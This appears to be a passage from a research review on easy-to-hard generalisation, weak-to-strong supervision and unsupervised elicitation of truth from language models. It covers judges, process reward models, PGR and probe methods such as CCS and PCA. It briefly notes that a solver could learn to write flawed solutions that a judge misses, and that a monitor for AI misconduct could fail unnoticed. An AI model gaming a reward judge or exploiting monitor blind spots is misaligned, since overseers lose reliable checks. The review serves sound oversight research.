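In one Level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway. The hallway is 10 metres long, but only 99 of the sampled solutions gave that answer, while 139 gave 36 metres. One of the wrong solutions treated hours and seconds as the same unit. The judge's scores added up to 23.7 for 10 metres and 11.3 for 36 metres, so weighted voting chose the right answer.

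Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and its advantage was larger on hard problems. The best combination, with 34 billion parameters and 1,024 solutions per problem, scored 52.5% on the full test. Majority voting scored 46.0% with only 256 solutions per problem, so the extra solutions may account for some of the difference.

Sun and colleagues take the larger advantage on hard problems as evidence that judges generalise better than solvers. But majority voting is wrong more often on hard problems, so a judge has more mistakes to correct and could help more even if it is less accurate there. The voting experiments also had no judge trained on hard problems, so they can't show how much a judge loses by training only on easy ones.

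The judge's scores can also serve as rewards in RL. These are the results for the 7-billion-weight solver trained on PRM800K with PPO, a widely used RL method:

| Training after SFT on easy problems | Easy test problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| RL on easy problems, using their answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| RL on hard problems, using their answers | 34.0% | 9.2% |
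| RL on all problems, using all the answers | 42.0% | 10.7% |
| RL on all problems, using easy answers and the judge | 45.4% | 14.9% |

The solver trained with the judge did best at both levels, beating even the one trained with the correct answers to the hard problems. With MetaMath, the same method reached 34.0% on the full test, while the best earlier RL system, which used problems of every level, reached 33.0%. This suggests that a developer may not need any labels for hard problems.

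However, most of the improvement was on easy problems. Adding the judge and the hard problems to RL on easy problems raised the score on hard test problems by 0.8 points, or two problems. The gain with MetaMath was also two problems. With DPO, another RL method, which trains on pairs of better and worse solutions, adding hard problems scored by the judge lowered accuracy on hard test problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. The judge clearly helps when choosing among solutions, but there is little evidence that training on its rewards makes the solver better at hard problems.

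Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit from choosing among computer programs. They trained a solver and a judge on introductory problems, then had the judge pick the best of 16 programs for harder ones. With the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, this raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved from 1 to 3 out of 100.

Reranking makes better use of the solver's existing abilities but doesn't extend them, because it can only choose among solutions the solver produces. Only 18.3% of the interview-level problems had a correct program among the 16 generated, so even a perfect judge could not have exceeded that rate. In mathematics, the solvers never found a correct solution to many Level 5 problems, however many they sampled.

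### Why judging might carry further than solving

The solution to a hard problem may consist mostly of easy steps. A judge that has learned to recognise a bad algebraic step in a short solution can often recognise the same mistake in a long one, without having to plan the solution. This may be why Sun and colleagues' outcome judges also generalised. Although the judges had trained only on final answers, their scores agreed better with labels for the individual steps than with labels for the final answer.

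There are also more general reasons why judging an answer can be easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares judging a fact with recognising a name on a list, which is usually easier than recalling it. A judge also makes only one choice, such as "true" or "false", while a solver has to get a whole sequence of tokens right. Some mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but can be very hard to find, such as a route that visits every city once. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to recognise correct answers perfectly without becoming much more likely to produce them.

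Judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one, though. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a solver needs only one correct answer, while a judge has to deal with any answer it gets. For instance, drawing two networks with different structures is easy, but telling whether two given networks differ in structure can be hard.

The evidence from advanced mathematics is mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check their own solutions to very hard problems, and found that they judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. Beating that rate takes little skill, because if 60% of a model's steps are correct, a judge that approves every step will be right 60% of the time. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that on hard problems, judging scores levelled off at around 0.7 for models that were poor at solving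 such problems.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, tested judges on 3,400 solutions, asking them to find the first wrong step or confirm that there was none. They concluded that existing process reward models typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives detailed results for a 7-billion-weight Qwen judge trained on PRM800K, whose problems come from MATH:

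| Source of problems | Found the first error | Accepted a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1% | 95.3% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 90.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 29.8% | 86.1% |

As the problems got harder, the judge missed many more errors but still accepted most correct solutions. It missed more partly because the solutions were longer, and an error is harder to locate among more steps. Even so, a solver trained against this judge could learn to write olympiad solutions with errors it misses.

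Rewarding a model only for correct final answers has a similar weakness. Among solutions with correct answers in Zheng and colleagues' data, 3.5% contained a faulty step on GSM8K, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

People also found it hard to judge problems they couldn't solve. Zheng and colleagues' annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, but they became slow and hesitant when they were unsure how to approach a problem. The researchers gave them reference solutions but still had to discard about 30% of the items, mostly because too few annotators agreed. No reference solution would exist for a question that nobody has answered.

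*AdaPRA* (2026) found a more encouraging result in data science. It had a model collect common mistakes from easy tasks, mostly involving tables of data, and turn them into a checklist for a judge. The judge's feedback improved the solver by 6.5 points on easy tasks and by 6.3 on hard ones, which included images, audio and molecules. The most frequent mistakes, such as repeating almost the same experiment, were general and common at both levels. Easy supervision should transfer well when hard tasks go wrong in the same ways as easy ones, and less well otherwise.

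### Imperfect labels from a weaker model

Easy-to-hard training uses correct labels, but only for easy items. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI instead finetuned strong models on a weak model's labels for items of every difficulty, including incorrect labels. The weak model represents a human supervising a superhuman model. The strong model could learn to imitate its supervisor's mistakes.

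They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. The formula resembles the SGR, but its baseline is the supervisor's score instead of the student's zero-shot score.

On language tasks, GPT-4 finetuned on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and its own when finetuned on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. But strong models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT responses people would prefer.

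Burns and colleagues also ran an easy-to-hard test with correct labels. They finetuned models on chess puzzles rated no higher than a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1,300. This often improved accuracy on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 or higher, the models did about as well as they did zero-shot, or slightly worse. Kordi and colleagues found the same pattern, but here the difficulty ratings come from people, so a model-based ranking can't be the only reason that gains fade.

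Burns and colleagues worry that pretraining makes their results look too good. GPT-4's pretraining data probably included simple science questions like those in their tests, along with people's answers. Training on the weak labels therefore only needed to bring out human-level performance that was already in the data. The pretraining data for a superhuman model might contain no such examples of its best abilities, which could make them harder to elicit.

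Burns and colleagues made a first attempt to address this with DINO, an image model pretrained without labels. They trained a linear probe on its activations, using labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The probe reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for a probe trained on correct labels, which gives a PGR of about 42%. So a model can outperform its supervisor without any labelled examples in pretraining. But people can easily classify these images, so the experiment doesn't show that the same would happen on a superhuman task.

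### Data in which truth is not the obvious pattern

Even a model that can tell correct answers from incorrect ones may instead rely on some other pattern in the data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how well different methods cope with this and two other problems they expect in real use. They used base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights, which judged claims true or false without writing out any reasoning.

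They compared these methods:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model labels examples for its own prompt, then relabels them over several rounds |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | A probe learns to give the "yes" and "no" versions of each claim confident, opposite scores |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | A probe uses the direction in which the difference between the two versions varies most |
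| Easy-to-hard probe | A probe trains on correctly labelled number comparisons |
| CCS with easy labels | A probe trains on unlabelled hard claims and labelled number comparisons together |
| Ensembles | Many probes vote, with weights based on their agreement or on their results on number comparisons |

The first three need no correct labels. Canavan and colleagues also included simple baselines, such as zero-shot prompting and random probes, and ceilings that used correct labels for the hard claims.

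**Features more prominent than truth.** In one dataset, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem. The prompt also attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. The attribution was therefore useless as evidence, but it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually by less than 2.

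The methods failed more seriously on political statements. Each statement was labelled as accurate or inaccurate and as left-wing or right-wing, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the predictions of every method except the PCA ensembles still matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

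**Unbalanced training sets.** Someone looking for rare misbehaviour will have mostly harmless examples. This should be a problem for CCS and PCA, which subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" version of a claim, and do the same for "no", to remove the effect of the word itself. If every claim in the training set is true, "yes" is always the right answer, so the subtraction also removes the difference between right and wrong.

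On GSM8K, CCS and PCA got much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as expected. But when all the solutions were incorrect, they did as well as with balanced data, or better, which is surprising because the same argument applies there.

A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It trained only on number comparisons, so the imbalance couldn't affect it, and it reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-weight model. With the 8-billion-weight model, it scored 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved with balanced data.

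These scores may partly reflect differences in writing style rather than the detection of malicious commands. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could separate some of the sequences by style.

**Questions without a definite answer.** A good judge should be unsure when there is no correct answer or when the model can't work it out. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. They then measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics:

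relative confidence = ½ × variance of maths scores / variance of all scores

Suppose a method scores correct mathematics solutions 1, incorrect ones −1 and every political opinion 0. Its relative confidence is 100%, because all the variation in its scores comes from the mathematics. If it instead scores half of the opinions 1 and the other half −1, its relative confidence is 50%.

Every method that used no labels for the hard claims scored below 60%, even though some of them reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Bootstrapped prompting labelled all the liberal opinions as correct. Some of the other methods had learned to separate mathematics from politics instead of true from false.

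Combining methods helped in some cases. The idea is to use unlabelled hard data to find several patterns that the model represents strongly, then use easy labels to identify which one represents truth. An ensemble may also include a probe for truth even when the most prominent pattern is something else. But the PCA ensembles that avoided political bias on the political statements did not avoid toxicity on the online comments. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges.

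This is a narrow test of easy-to-hard generalisation. The only purely easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on number comparisons, which differ from political statements and computer commands in subject as well as difficulty. Canavan and colleagues didn't finetune any models, and they didn't put correctly labelled easy examples in a prompt, which is how Hase and colleagues got their best-known results. A few easy political facts in the prompt might have shown the model that the task was about accuracy.

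### What standard benchmarks leave out

Exam questions like those in ARC and MMLU avoid most of these problems. Each has a definite answer, and the correct option usually isn't the one that a professor endorses or that fits a political view. Canavan and colleagues argue that success on such data overstates how well these methods would work in practice.

The failures could also go unnoticed. Suppose a company trains a monitor to detect when an AI system breaks the law in ways that people would miss. If the monitor has learned to recognise suspicious-sounding language instead, it may do well on every case that people can check and fail on the others, where nobody has the labels needed to discover the failures.

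Canavan and colleagues still consider ensembles worth pursuing, as well as methods that combine easy labels with unlabelled hard data. They also mention more demanding consistency checks than those in CCS, and using a rough classifier to balance the training data. They recommend testing new methods on data with the problems expected in real use. Their tests don't cover models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

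Bowkis and colleagues suggest replacing tasks that nobody can judge with tasks that only experts can judge, or with research questions answered only after a model's training data ends. Either would suit an easy-to-hard experiment. For the first, non-experts could label the items they understand, researchers could train a solver and a judge on those labels, and experts could then score the solver's answers to the remaining items. Comparing the judge's scores with the experts' would show whether the judge had missed the mistakes that non-experts would have missed.
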